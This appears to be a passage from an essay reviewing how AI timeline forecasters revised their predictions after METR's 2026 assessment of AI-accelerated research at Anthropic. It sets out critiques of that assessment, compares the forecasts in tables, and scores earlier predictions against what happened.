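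Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thought these forecasters were right to revise their forecasts but had done so late. OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and he asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm it. He changed his own forecast only slightly, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

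His criticism is easier to make in hindsight. Anthropic sells AI, so its estimates of its own acceleration deserved less trust than an outsider's. But people who discounted the company's statements should also have discounted parts of METR's report, since much of its data came from Anthropic, which had heavily redacted the public version.

### The case against 2027

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes about the economics of AI, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. On 22 November, he explained in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) why he had become less comfortable with them.

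His most important objection is about what follows a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the AI Futures Project's model, TED-AI is another milestone that AI research can reach. Many people with long timelines dispute this, arguing that AI would still need data from fields outside AI research, which nobody can gather quickly. METR studied only how fast AI was helping to improve AI, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds about the later step.

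Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he estimates that doubling the growth rate of experimental computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. He thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive will want them to run more experiments. But if Anthropic bought the extra computing power for that reason, AI still indirectly caused part of the acceleration.

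Tadepalli is most sceptical of the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, because they answered informal polls by adding emoji to messages. He had found in an earlier analysis that a sevenfold acceleration would be enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He then worked out that this acceleration would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models, an implication he doubts the researchers themselves would accept.

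Tadepalli's figures fit a simple rule, in which making researchers s times as fast is worth as much as having s² times as many of them. Adding people helps less than making the same people faster, because they duplicate one another's work and some steps have to happen in order. A company that would give up a fraction f of its researchers to keep its AI models then has an implied speed-up of

s = 1 / √(1 − f)

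If f is 98%, s is about 7. OpenAI's researchers would typically have given up 40% of staff, which implies a speed-up of only 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, and he expects the true effect to be slightly higher.

OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to use its best models instead of GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so it is close to the right baseline for explaining an acceleration that began around October. A more serious weakness is that answers from OpenAI's staff cannot show how much AI helps people at Anthropic.

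Tadepalli's remaining evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Many observers, including him, had stopped counting it among the leading companies, partly because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research. By November, Google's newest Gemini models were again scoring very well on benchmarks, though DeepMind's published data on research automation resembled OpenAI's more than METR's account of Anthropic. If AI assistance already decided the race, DeepMind should have had more trouble catching up. But it may have caught up by copying known methods, and Tadepalli accepts that its internal models may still be behind.

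OpenAI's own report supported his doubts. According to Mother Jones, it found only a small increase in the models' rate of improvement on a measure similar to METR's. The report also contained more public data than METR's. Either Anthropic was accelerating much more than its main rival, or at least one of the two measurements was misleading.

### Forecasters who moved less or moved later

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later, from April 2027 to August 2028, the opposite direction from the AI Futures Project's forecast. Much of that delay may have been part of the general lengthening of timelines in late 2025, but these two forecasts don't show when the change happened. In the first half of 2026, the forecast on a separate Metaculus question, about the first general AI system, moved earlier, from November 2033 to October 2032, so someone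 could cite Metaculus for either longer or shorter timelines.

In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a much later date, with the median expert expecting AGI in 2050. Under the institute's demanding standard, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and would be later without that condition. The experts answered in April and May, too early to consider METR's assessment. AI could automate AI research in 2028 and still fall short of the institute's standard for many years if skills in other occupations prove hard to teach.

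Wiblin's July review of the year's timelines was more moderate because he thought agents had become useful without any fundamental breakthrough. Gary Marcus still objected that generative AI was unreliable.

Naam objected because he had estimated short time horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google. He admires the forecasters and calls many of their earlier predictions stunningly accurate, but thinks they should now rely on records of real work instead of benchmarks. He used little data from Anthropic because it had published nothing as detailed, so his evidence and METR's come mostly from different companies, and both could be correct.

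The table lists the main revisions. Dates for different milestones are not comparable, and some entries are probabilities or warnings, not medians.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Faster growth in horizons, and a lower requirement |
| Lifland, April | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in horizons |
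| Kokotajlo, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment |
| Lifland, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | METR's assessment |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | No date | Under 50% in 2027 | Only a minor change, since he had already revised his view |
| Tadepalli, November | Superintelligence | No date | Unlikely in 2027 | Other causes of the acceleration, and doubts about staff reports |
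| Christiano, November | AI takeover | No date | Possible within 6 to 12 months | Very rapid progress |
| Metaculus, to July | Weakly general AI | April 2027 | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, to July | First general AI system | November 2033 | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June | Better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | No comparable date | 2050, if before 2100 | None for the date |

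### The record so far

None of these milestones has arrived, but some of the forecasters' shorter-term predictions can now be checked. Most of those predictions underestimated how fast agents would improve on tests in 2026.

Early in 2025, Greenblatt thought there were good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he noted that horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress had sped up, but without the large jump he had considered plausible, so he lengthened his timeline.

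Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours by March, nine months before the date Greenblatt had calculated from the trend. Greenblatt had been too optimistic about the previous half-year, but this time he was too pessimistic. According to thezvi, he also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is well above that.

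Greenblatt's August 2025 post for Redwood Research, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), also contains a forecast that is still open. He considered it unlikely that AI would complete one-month tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. Even if it did, he thought full automation of AI research was unlikely to follow by then. In his view, automation before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. Naam put the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about four hours. Reaching one working month, or 167 hours, would take 5.4 more doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would happen in about January 2028. If Naam's figure is right and METR's tasks are a fair test, the recent trend now leads to one-month tasks at roughly the date Greenblatt considered unlikely.

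| Forecast | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then substantially speed up AI research in 2027 | April 2025 | Order of events right so far, at about 65% to 90% of the pace on most measures |
| Greenblatt: 16-hour horizon by the end of 2026, if the trend continues | October 2025 | At least 16 hours by March 2026 |
| Kokotajlo: progress slows once companies cannot keep scaling up reinforcement learning | December 2025 | No slowdown on Epoch's index by September 2026 |
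| Cotra: 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | Before February 2026 | About 12 hours in February and at least 16 in March |
| AI Futures model with Kokotajlo's parameters: under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | August 2026 | METR's estimate implies about 1.7, at one company |

*AI 2027* looks good in this comparison because it predicted that progress would speed up and described the order of events correctly, though most of its measurable predictions were too early. People who expected slower progress better predicted how useful agents would be outside programming in 2025. Neither group was right about everything, and all these scores come from a short period and count the same few models several times.

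The forecasters based their April revisions on new evidence. They named the new measurements, said which inputs they had changed, and kept the model largely as it was. However, Kokotajlo could have revised his forecast sooner. In December he already expected his private information to shorten his timeline, and a forecaster who expects to change a date in a known direction should change it right away.

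In the November statements, the forecasters' mood is harder to separate from the evidence. Kokotajlo wrote that he was scared, sad and angry. Those feelings are understandable if his forecast is right, and they do not make it wrong. But several of the most alarmed people belong to a small community and were reacting to the same report, so their statements are not independent evidence. Cotra works at the organisation that wrote the report, and Mother Jones notes that she and Christiano are married.

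Tadepalli complains that people's reactions were suspiciously one-sided. The AI Futures Project cannot have ignored OpenAI's report of only a small acceleration, because it published its new dates before that report came out. But a forecaster who moved a date by three years because of METR's findings at Anthropic should move it back somewhat because of OpenAI's result.
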